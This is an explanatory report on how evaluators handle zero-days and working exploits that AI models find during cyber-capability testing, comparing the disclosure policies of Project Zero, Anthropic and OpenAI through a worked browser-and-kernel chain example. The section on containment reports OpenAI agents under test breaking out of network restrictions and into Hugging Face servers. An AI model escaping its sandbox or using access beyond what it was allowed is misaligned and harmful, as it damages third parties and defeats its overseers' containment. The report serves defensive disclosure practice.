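# Handling real zero-days and working exploits produced during AI capability testing

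## What a test can produce and what must then be decided

Before releasing a large AI model, the company that built it tests how well it can attack computers. Government institutes, contractors and academic groups run such tests too, and "evaluator" here means whoever runs one. The model usually works as an agent, which means that it can run commands, read the results and try again for hours without a person directing it. The evaluator gives it a piece of software and asks for a weakness, or for a program that exploits one. Sometimes the model finds a zero-day, a flaw that is new even to the vendor (the company or open-source project responsible for the software). The evaluator then knows of a flaw that has no patch, and anyone else who learns of it can attack people whose software is fully up to date.

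The best-known case became public on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that a few weeks of testing had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven large companies and foundations, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, to look for flaws in their own systems. The technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model had written exploits for all of the major browsers.

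Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic withheld the details. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the company had not published how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic has since reported that outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, which answers part of that complaint. However, the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of what its models had flagged, and the company sends them the most severe findings first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar results for its model GPT-6 Astra, so the capability is not confined to one developer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a contractor that tested the model, describes more such results.

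### From a crash to a chain

Most of what a test yields is well short of an attack. Typically the program under test stops, or a checking tool inside it reports that the program touched memory it shouldn't have. Either kind of crash proves little. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, had agents try to reproduce 344 known flaws (already reported or patched) in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and traced each crash to its cause. In V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, an agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced crashes on 42 tasks, but the intended flaw caused the crash in only 23 of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines everything at this stage as a "candidate", whether it is a crash or just a possible flaw that the model has flagged.

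A candidate becomes a validated flaw when somebody reproduces it, finds the cause and establishes that it matters for security. They also have to check whether it is new. One of the three flaws that surfaced in the work of Lee and colleagues was a duplicate. From this point the evaluator has to keep the details secret, because a skilled attacker would know where to look from one sentence naming the file and the mistake.

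The next product is a proof of concept, the least code needed to show that the flaw is real, for example by causing the crash on demand. Vendors want one because it lets them confirm the report and test a fix. It is usually of little use to an attacker, but one that crashes a machine over the network can serve as an attack without changes. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw of this kind in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker repeatedly crash any machine that answered a network connection.

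A working exploit goes further and uses the flaw to gain control or access. How much further varies enormously, as three cases from the same account show:

- In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a flaw that let an attacker write a few stray bytes into memory. The team thought it would be hard to build an exploit on that.
- In a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware, it found a more serious flaw and tried to exploit it, without success.
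- In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and then, with no human help after the first instruction, wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service.

A working exploit is much more dangerous to lose than a description of a flaw, because a thief only has to run it. With only the description, the thief would still have to write the exploit, and professional testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Evaluators still have a good reason to attempt an exploit, because the attempt can show whether a flaw is dangerous. From reading the FreeBSD code, the team might have concluded that the system's standard protections made the flaw harmless, but trying to exploit it showed that those protections did not apply.

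*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models could get from crashing a program to controlling it. It divided exploitation into 16 steps, from executing the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice, and gave models 41 known V8 flaws together with the patches. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one flaw and only through its maker's command-line tool. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for Astra on the same benchmark, but cautioned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. Getting from a crash to an exploit is still difficult on other targets. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested agents on the first building blocks of an exploit for an operating-system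 kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Without a sample proof of concept, the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. Agents could cause the crash but then failed to turn it into anything useful.

A working exploit often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory, and modern systems have several layers of defence. An exploit chain uses several exploits in sequence to get through them all. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen chains of two to four flaws against the Linux kernel. They also report one that began in a browser, where a victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to write to the operating system's kernel. Installing every available update does not protect against such a chain. The flaws may also be in several vendors' products, in which case no single vendor can fix them all.

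### Why live targets produce zero-days

Whether a test produces zero-days depends mostly on the software that the evaluator chooses. A prepared target is software set up for the test, usually an old version with a known flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026), for instance, contains 520 such flaws in ordinary applications, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The evaluator knows the flaw beforehand, and an exploit that works on the old version should fail against anyone who has installed the patch. Many people have not installed it, so these exploits can still do harm. A live target is the current, fully patched version that people use. A model that breaks into a live target through a flaw in the code has almost always found a zero-day, because the vendor has not fixed the flaw and most likely does not know about it.

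Evaluators moved to live targets partly to measure capability better. Mythos Preview solved most of the older benchmarks, and when a flaw was already known, Carlini and colleagues could not easily tell whether the model had worked out the answer or remembered it from its training data. A model cannot remember a flaw that nobody has described. OpenAI has a further reason to use live targets. One of its two conditions for rating a model "Critical" for cybersecurity is that the model can develop working zero-day exploits in many well-defended real systems without human help, which seems hard to establish with old flaws alone.

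Irregular tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and found several zero-days in the process, including one in a widely deployed database system. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an academic project that found 39 zero-days in Microsoft Windows components and reported all of them to Microsoft.

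Prepared targets are safer, but real programs contain flaws besides the one being tested, and an agent looking for that one can find another. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asked agents only to reproduce old flaws in open-source projects, but about ten of the crashes came from previously unknown flaws. Lee and colleagues check for this in their grading. They run each proof of concept on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version, and a crash on the latest suggests a new flaw. Across roughly 2,000 runs they found two zero-days, both in V8. The researchers developed one of these into full code execution themselves, and Google paid them a $20,000 bounty. When OpenAI used a private set of 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws, Astra used two zero-days that were not in the set as part of a chain.

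Other groups have also found zero-days during testing. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation tool, found during a test on other flaws, and *MobileCybench* (2026) reports 23 previously unreported flaws in Android applications. In the one study that allows a count, the rate per run is low. But evaluators do many runs, so even those who use only prepared targets need a plan for handling a zero-day.

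### A chain across two vendors

An invented case will help to compare the possible plans. An evaluator tests a model on a current browser running on a current operating system, and the model produces a chain of three zero-days. Two are in the browser. The page flaw lets a malicious web page run code inside the sandbox, the confined space in which the browser handles web pages, and the sandbox flaw lets that code escape with an ordinary user's rights. The third, the kernel flaw, is in the operating system, which a different vendor makes, and it turns those rights into full control of the machine.

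A patch for any one of the three flaws breaks this chain, but an attacker who knows the other two needs only a replacement for the patched one. The kernel flaw is also useful on its own to anyone who already has an ordinary account on a machine. The vendors may work at different speeds. If, for example, the browser vendor ships its fixes in two weeks and the kernel vendor needs three months, anything the evaluator publishes about the full chain in between could lead an attacker to the kernel flaw.

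The evaluator then has six decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Contain the run. An agent that can build a chain can also use it on the machines around it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test used unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's team ran Mythos Preview in a container with no connection to the internet or to other systems.
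2. Validate the finding. Anthropic has a second copy of the model weed out trivial reports, after which human specialists check the serious ones. In the example, somebody must confirm each flaw separately, since a chain can work even though the model's explanation of one part is wrong.
3. Identify the vendor. This is less obvious than it sounds. V8 is part of Chrome, but also of Microsoft's Edge browser and of Node.js, which runs on servers, so a flaw in it concerns several organisations that ship their own updates.
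4. Report. The evaluator must choose between sending a description, a proof of concept and the whole exploit, and must settle whether the browser vendor should hear about the kernel flaw. It must also decide whether to tell anyone else, such as a government.
5. Hold the code. Copies exist in the agent's working files and in the logs of the run, and perhaps in backups. Custody is control over who holds, copies, uses and destroys all of these.
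6. Publish. The evaluator decides when to release details and how many, and what it can say about the test result in the meantime.

Much of this is familiar from ordinary security research. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adapts an international standard into four phases (discovery, reporting, validation and remedy), then adds public awareness and installation of the fix. Validation comes after reporting in this sequence, but evaluators of AI models have good reason to validate a flaw before reporting it. According to *MobileCybench*, agents now report flaws faster than the people who maintain open-source projects can review them. The sequence also has no phase for containing the finder, which was rarely necessary with human researchers.

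### Who may decide

For now, the evaluator's own policy settles most of these questions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 90 days before publication, whereas OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* usually waits for the vendor's consent. Evaluators write these policies themselves and can change them. Schneier on Security objects that a private company is deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure get defended first.

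Contracts limit that freedom. When a contractor such as Irregular tests another company's model, the two need to agree on who reports a flaw and who keeps the exploit code. Vendors attach terms to their bug bounties, and Anthropic's team followed those terms and worked offline when it examined closed-source software. Confidentiality clauses can also hinder reporting. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, partners in Project Glasswing asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later adapted so that important findings could be shared more widely.

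The law takes precedence over both. Most countries make it a crime to break into another person's computer without permission, which is one reason for evaluators to test on their own copy of the software. Governments may also want to know about a flaw or obtain the exploit itself, and an evaluator's policy gives little protection against a legal order.

Within these limits, people hold four main views on what the evaluator should do with the three flaws. Supporters of a disclosure deadline would report the flaws privately to both vendors and publish them on a stated day, whether or not a patch exists. Others would let the vendors decide when to publish, since they know how long a sound fix takes. Some would also tell a government, and accept that it may keep certain flaws secret for intelligence, military or police use. A fourth group thinks the evaluator should have designed the test so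 that it never produced a live exploit.

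## Reporting to the vendor and publishing at a deadline

The argument for a disclosure deadline is that vendors often fix flaws slowly without one. Google started Project Zero in 2014 to look for zero-days in widely used software, including Google's own. According to Project Zero (2019), a set of answers that the team last updated in July 2025, its researchers had previously let vendors decide when a flaw became public, and had worked that way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. This is not very surprising, because fixing a flaw takes engineers away from other work, customers don't complain about a flaw they have never heard of, and customers bear most of the damage if attackers find it in the meantime.

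With a deadline, the vendor knows which day its customers will learn of the flaw and ask for a patch. By July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor became 40 per cent faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. These are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors might have sped up anyway, but the same researchers had seen much worse results without a deadline.

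Supporters also think users deserve to know about unpatched flaws, because they can then switch off the affected service, restrict access to it or watch for attacks. Google uses this argument in its company-wide policy, which gives vendors only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. Google accepts that seven days may be too short for a patch, but thinks it is long enough for the vendor to publish advice. Project Zero adds that withholding details hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers will reverse-engineer a patch to learn what it fixed, while few defenders have the resources to do so.

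One objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that criminals could use it. Project Zero replies that its reports usually cover one link of an exploit chain, that turning one into a reliable attack takes a lot more work, and that anyone able to do that work could find another flaw to use instead. This reply is less convincing for an evaluator of AI models, because the evaluator in the three-flaw example has every link, and models can now do in hours much of the work that used to keep less skilled attackers out.

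### How 90 days became the standard

Disclosure deadlines existed before Project Zero. CERT/CC already had a 45-day policy, Yahoo gave vendors 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, gave them 120 days. Google (2015) cited all three when it extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of the company, and called its own choice "middle-of-the-road".

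By then the deadline had already caused a quarrel. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) reported that Project Zero had published flaws in Microsoft's and Apple's software that January, before either company had patched them. Tech Brew recalled this year that Microsoft had accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment. In February Google added a grace period, agreeing to wait if a vendor had scheduled a patch for a specific day within two weeks after the deadline. Project Zero describes a case that showed the need for this, where a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

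Project Zero took longer to settle when to publish after a patch. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw much earlier. The following year it switched to a rule called "90+30" (Willis, 2021). If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team published 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77. If the vendor missed the 90-day deadline, the team published without the 30-day wait.

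In July 2025 the team also began announcing each report within about a week of making it. The notice includes the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that many flaws are in components, such as chip drivers, that other companies build into their own products. The component's maker may have a fix long before those companies pass it on to users' phones, and with an early notice the companies know to expect one.

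### Google's rules since November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the patch buffer and the grace period. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether the vendor fixed it in the first week or has not fixed it at all. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to large language models. Attackers can use them to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting a month after the patch mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. The models also make it more likely that someone else will find the flaw before the deadline. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate individual dates.

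Few exceptions to Project Zero's 90-day deadline remain. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), flaws under active attack still fall under Google's seven-day rule. Project Zero may publish early if the details are already public or if the vendor asks it to. Hardware flaws can still get more time, and the team allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Severity doesn't change the deadline because, in Project Zero's view, attackers are no more likely to find a more severe flaw, even though it does more harm to users.

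The vendors that Project Zero consulted warned that a harsh deadline would push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones reported by others. The team had already conceded that some vendors do this. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the objection to a sudden change was fair, but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

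Project Zero's own records suggest that the vendors have a point. *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had fixed by 3 November. Vendors fixed 19 of these within 30 days, and the median fix took 42 days. Another six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. If vendors get no faster by 2028, Project Zero will publish about two-thirds of its flaws before a patch exists. Its claim that deadlines do attackers little good assumed that only a handful of flaws would be published unpatched. The team is relying on vendors to speed up again, as they did after 2014, and has given them a little over a year.

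Google also has an AI agent that looks for flaws, Big Sleep, which Project Zero runs jointly with Google DeepMind. Google has not treated its findings as a special case. Willis wrote in 2025 that Big Sleep would join the trial of early notices, which then supplemented the 90+30 policy. Google's *A summer of security* says the agent's reports go through the company's "industry-standard disclosure process", with a public list of those already disclosed. It is less clear whether the shorter deadlines will apply to Big Sleep. If they do not, its findings would presumably fall under the company-wide policy of sharing details after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a fix.

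### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic wrote its policy specifically for flaws its Claude models find. The version dated 6 March 2026, a month before the announcement of Mythos Preview, applies to every report the company sends before 2027.

Anthropic's policy covers only open-source software and closed-source software that Anthropic is authorised to examine. It does not cover the kernel flaw in the example if the operating system is closed-source and its vendor has never agreed to such research. The policy also doesn't bind other evaluators.

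A human researcher should normally review and confirm a finding before the report goes out. Anthropic labels the report as AI-generated and attaches a candidate patch if it has the source code and its tools can produce one. Before sending a large batch of reports to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainer on a pace they can sustain.

Anthropic then aims to publish details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever comes first. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. This is looser than Google's old grace period, which required the vendor to name the patch date. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible 7 more. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer on severity, but credible evidence of exploitation triggers the 7-day target regardless of the maintainer's view.

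If a maintainer has not answered after 30 days, Anthropic tries to involve an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC, that may have better contacts. Anthropic publishes when the original deadline arrives. When the same mistake affects many projects, it aims to warn all of them before anything becomes public.

Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing "full technical details", so that people can install the patch first. It may shorten this wait if the details are already public or if publishing them would help stop an ongoing attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or the software is unusually widespread. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances", such as when a fix is exceptionally complex.

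The human-review clause has come under the most strain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, without a check by one of its outside firms. Some maintainers had asked for everything in bulk. In October it also launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports to open-source projects that sign up, with no human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that these findings have no mandatory deadline. A 90-day period may start if Anthropic later validates one.

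It makes sense not to set a deadline on an unconfirmed claim. Professional testers who checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner found only one that was invalid, though 11 were duplicates. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, said he went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. However, a real flaw in an unreviewed report can now stay unpatched indefinitely, with no set date for telling users about it.

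On 16 November, three days after Project Zero, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for reports from 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that vendors will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. If a vendor does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will turn to a coordinator. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before publishing. The 7-day rule is unchanged. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor.

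### The three flaws on a calendar

Suppose Anthropic reports all three flaws under the March policy on day 0, and no attacker is using them. The browser vendor patches its two flaws on day 30, and the kernel vendor patches the third on day 85. With a 45-day buffer after each patch, Anthropic can publish full details of the browser flaws on day 75 and of the kernel flaw on day 130. An account of the whole chain has to explain all three flaws, so Anthropic has to wait until day 130 to publish it.

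From day 75 to day 85, Anthropic may publish the browser flaws while the kernel flaw still has no patch, so any mention of the full chain could point attackers to the kernel flaw. Anthropic's policy covers findings individually and has no clause on chains. The company could publish the browser flaws without mentioning the chain. It could also use its right to lengthen the buffer and hold everything until day 130, but defenders would then wait 55 days longer for details of the browser flaws.

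Suppose the kernel vendor never answers. Anthropic goes to a coordinator on day 30, and if that fails too, it publishes on day 90. The buffer never starts, because it runs from the release of a patch. So the kernel flaw becomes public 40 days earlier than it would have if the vendor had fixed it. A deadline is supposed to give more time to vendors that patch than to vendors that stay silent, even though the result looks perverse.

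By day 90 an attacker can read about all three flaws. The browser patches break the chain, but the kernel flaw still works against a fully updated system, so users remain at risk until the vendor patches it. Anthropic's wording leaves open how much it would publish about an unpatched flaw. It could, for instance, describe the risk and a workaround but withhold the exploit.

The table compares the day of full publication under each set of rules, assuming that all three flaws are high-severity, that full details of an unpatched flaw are published at the deadline, and that nobody grants an extension or exception.

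| Rules | Browser flaws, patch on day 30 | Kernel flaw, patch on day 85 | Kernel flaw, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Day 75 | Day 130 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 60 | Day 115 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

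Under Project Zero's present rule, users have 60 days to install the browser patches before the details are published, but only five days to install the kernel patch. Under a 30-day deadline, a kernel vendor that needs 85 days to produce a patch would leave its users exposed to a published flaw for 55 days. Anthropic could avoid that by agreeing to a longer timeline if it decides that an operating system counts as hard to update. Project Zero has kept no such option for ordinary software.

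### Whether Anthropic published on time

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed Anthropic's disclosures since April 2026. On 9 June, its researcher Garrity argued in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself. Anthropic promised details after 90 days or a patch, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere said it would wait 45 days after a patch. Garrity also pointed out that ten findings were more than 90 days old and had not appeared in the public ledger where Anthropic tracks its reports, and that another 168 would reach 90 days within a month.

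The two clauses don't contradict each other if they refer to different things. "Details" could mean a short public notice naming the product and the flaw, and "full technical details" could mean the cause, the steps to reproduce it and the exploit. For a browser flaw patched on day 30, the notice would then come out on day 30 and the rest on day 75. This reading fits Anthropic's stated purpose for the buffer, which is to delay "detailed exploitation information".

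However, Anthropic does not seem to read its own policy this way. In its May update on Project Glasswing, it described its policy as a single publication, either at 90 days or about 45 days after an earlier patch. In its ledger, Anthropic likewise hides even the project's name until what it calls the disclosure window closes, then reveals the name, the type of flaw and usually its analysis together. Any earlier notice has to come from the maintainer. The "whichever comes first" clause is also very close to the wording of Google's company-wide policy, which has no patch buffer, so Anthropic may have added a buffer to a sentence written for a policy without one. The dates in the worked example follow the May reading, but another evaluator that borrows the policy should rewrite the clause.

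The policy also doesn't define when the 90 days start. They start at discovery in the May update, but at the report to the maintainer in the company's later announcements. Thousands of findings are waiting for review, so the two dates can be months apart.

Garrity's complaint about missed deadlines is mostly right. A flaw can be more than 90 days old and not yet due for publication, because a patch on day 85 moves publication to day 130, 45 days later. Some of the findings may also have been unreviewed reports, which made up 1,129 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had sent by late May. But the ten oldest had all passed 90 days by 9 June. Even if their maintainers had taken the 14-day extension and Anthropic had then waited the full 45 days, the details were due by 7 August. The ledger did not change until 26 August. Unless Anthropic had used a discretionary exception for all ten, it missed its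 own deadlines.

Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger in September, up from 27 in June. He noted that the ledger gave reveal dates earlier than when the entries actually appeared. By November, the ledger included the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April, whose absence Garrity had found odd.

Maintainers had already fixed these flaws. A deadline matters most for unfixed flaws, and Anthropic has held back from publishing those when their deadlines passed. When it announced the shorter periods in November, it also gave maintainers 30 more days before it would publish high- and critical-severity flaws that had already passed the 90-day mark. Leniency is understandable when one company sends thousands of reports to volunteers, some of whom have asked it to slow down. But Project Zero attributes its results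 to consistent enforcement, and by July 2025 it had made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Maintainers who have watched Anthropic let deadlines pass have less reason to expect it to enforce the next one. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company leaves its timelines open-ended by default, and so far Anthropic's practice has been closer to that approach than its written policy is.

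## Reporting to the vendor and letting the vendor set the pace

Disclosure deadlines date from a time when human researchers filed the reports. An AI model can now produce more than a hundred reports on one product in two weeks, and people who want vendors to control the timing think fixed deadlines don't work at that volume. Suppose a small team needs one working day to fix each flaw, or about 64 fixes in 90 days. If an evaluator sends 300 reports at once and keeps to a 90-day deadline, the other 236 flaws become public without a patch. Deadlines are meant to discourage delay, but this team isn't delaying, so publication mostly helps attackers.

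Each report also takes more work than finders tend to assume. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) says that for curl he checks the claim, judges its severity, writes a patch, works out when the bug was introduced, writes a public advisory and corresponds with the finder. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) points out that maintainers then have to test the patch on every version they support, and companies that build the software into their own products have to test it again. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer maintainers candidate patches, so the post's claim that language models help with none of this is too strong, but somebody still has to check those patches.

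OpenAI argues for open-ended timing partly because good fixes can take longer. When it announced its policy in June 2025, it expected its models to find more flaws and more complex ones, which might need closer collaboration and more time "to resolve sustainably". A bad patch can also introduce a new flaw. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, and the patches for it accidentally created another, called Fragnesia. *Flooded Zones Part 2* blames haste, but Kim's quoted remarks only establish that the patches caused the second flaw.

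Dirty Frag also shows what happens when a flaw is published without a patch. Kim had agreed to keep the flaw secret until Linux distributors were ready, but the secrecy broke down early and he published. Anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could then use a public exploit to take over the machine, and no distributor had a fix. The kernel flaw in the three-flaw example is of the same kind. No deadline caused Kim's publication, but an evaluator who published a working exploit for an unpatched flaw on day 90 would leave defenders in the same position.

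Vendors can also tell which flaws are most urgent, but a finder's uniform deadline would treat them all alike. In October 2026, curl had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. One was rated high, a grade the project had given only twice since 2021, so the team brought the whole release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026) said in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that no details would come out before the fix.

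### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's outbound policy, in the version of 22 September 2025, covers both open-source and commercial software. Unlike Anthropic's, it does not require the vendor of closed-source software to have authorised the research. The steps before publication are fairly conventional:

1. OpenAI validates each finding for its effect on security. The report usually includes the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept.
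2. A security engineer reviews the report before it goes out. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the review.
3. OpenAI reports privately, normally through the vendor's own channel, and avoids public bug trackers. It generally doesn't take part in bug bounties.
4. A disclosure team checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected product and, if so, brings in the relevant internal teams.

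OpenAI then commits to no strict timeline. It usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but lists other circumstances in which it may go ahead:

- There is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw.
- Contacting the vendor may be futile, for instance because nobody answers.
- The vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action, or has not shown "appropriate diligence" since hearing of the flaw.
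- Publication is essential to protect the rights, privacy, safety, security or property of OpenAI, its users or others, or to protect the public interest.
- The law requires it.

Without the vendor's consent, OpenAI may also tell coordination centres, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and similar bodies in other countries, either in addition to the vendor or instead of it. The policy also allows publication when timelines shift or when the two sides disagree materially about severity or patching. OpenAI can depart from the policy, which creates no contract and isn't supposed to be relied on.

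The vendor controls the timing only while OpenAI thinks the vendor is behaving reasonably. OpenAI can publish in almost any situation where Project Zero would. The main difference is that nobody can predict when OpenAI will do so. When OpenAI is the vendor, it asks for similar treatment. Its *CVE assignment policy* says that keeping a flaw private can protect users until there is a fix or sufficient mitigation, and that OpenAI will then agree on a disclosure timeline with the finder.

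The engineer's review spares maintainers from false alarms, but real flaws may have to wait at the evaluator until an engineer is free, and the vendor can't start on a fix in the meantime. Anthropic had this problem in May 2026, when it held 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws that it had not yet disclosed. OpenAI has tried to avoid this delay by paying for more reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security company Trail of Bits agree with each project on what help it wants, check every finding by hand and often write the patch. The project decides which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reported that more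 than 30 projects had signed up, which is still a tiny share of all open-source projects.

### The three flaws without a deadline

Suppose OpenAI finds the chain described earlier. An engineer reviews all three flaws. OpenAI then sends the page and sandbox flaws to the browser vendor and the kernel flaw to the operating-system vendor. The policy has no rule on chains, so OpenAI has to decide whether to tell the browser vendor about the kernel flaw.

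The browser vendor patches on day 30 and agrees to publication. OpenAI can publish then, or wait until the kernel vendor has patched on day 85 and agreed too. No deadline forces OpenAI to describe half the exploit chain while the other half still works. This is an advantage over Anthropic's written policy, under which the details of the browser flaws are due for publication on day 75 unless Anthropic uses its discretion. OpenAI cannot stop the browser vendor from publishing its own advisory, but vendors are often cautious about publishing details. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix.

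If the kernel vendor never answers, OpenAI may publish or turn to a coordinator, but it has not said how many days it will wait. A vendor that replies every month but ships no fix is a harder case, because someone at OpenAI has to judge whether the vendor is still being diligent. OpenAI faces commercial pressure to decide that it is, since large software vendors may also be OpenAI's customers or partners.

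Users of the operating system have no set date for learning about the flaw and get no early notice like Project Zero's, so they can't take precautions. Meanwhile, OpenAI can protect its own machines because its staff check them for the affected product at the start.

Even vendors with plenty of money can take years to fix a flaw. In late 2022 the researcher Lyra Rebane privately reported one in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and Edge, and Google's developers called it serious. In 2026 its details, including exploit code, appeared on the project's bug tracker. Rebane assumed that Google had fixed the flaw, but it hadn't, according to a press report quoted in a comment under *Flooded Zones Part 2*. Google had set the pace for more than three years, and users had no warning until this accidental disclosure.

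### What happened with Firefox

Mozilla's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a vendor deciding how it wants to receive a model's findings. The work began as a capability test in late 2025, when Anthropic noticed that its model Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all of the CyberGym benchmark and built a harder test from old Firefox flaws. When the next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced many of those flaws, the team moved on to testing it against the current version of Firefox.

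*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then confirmed it again. They filed a report with a description and a patch that the model had written and they had checked. By the time they had filed it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

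While Anthropic's team was sorting through the crashes, a Mozilla researcher got in touch. After the two sides discussed how they worked, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, even when it was unsure whether a crash mattered for security. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 official vulnerability entries, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 or so reports were for ordinary bugs.

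Mozilla was pleased with the bug reports it received from Anthropic's red team, even though four out of five should not have been sent by the usual standard of a good security report. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* concedes that "skepticism is earned" about AI reports, because so many have been false alarms that wasted open-source projects' time. It says these were different because each came with a minimal test case, a short input that triggers the problem, so engineers could verify it quickly and began landing fixes within hours. Some of the less serious findings were ones Mozilla's automated testing tools usually catch, but others were logic errors of kinds those tools had missed.

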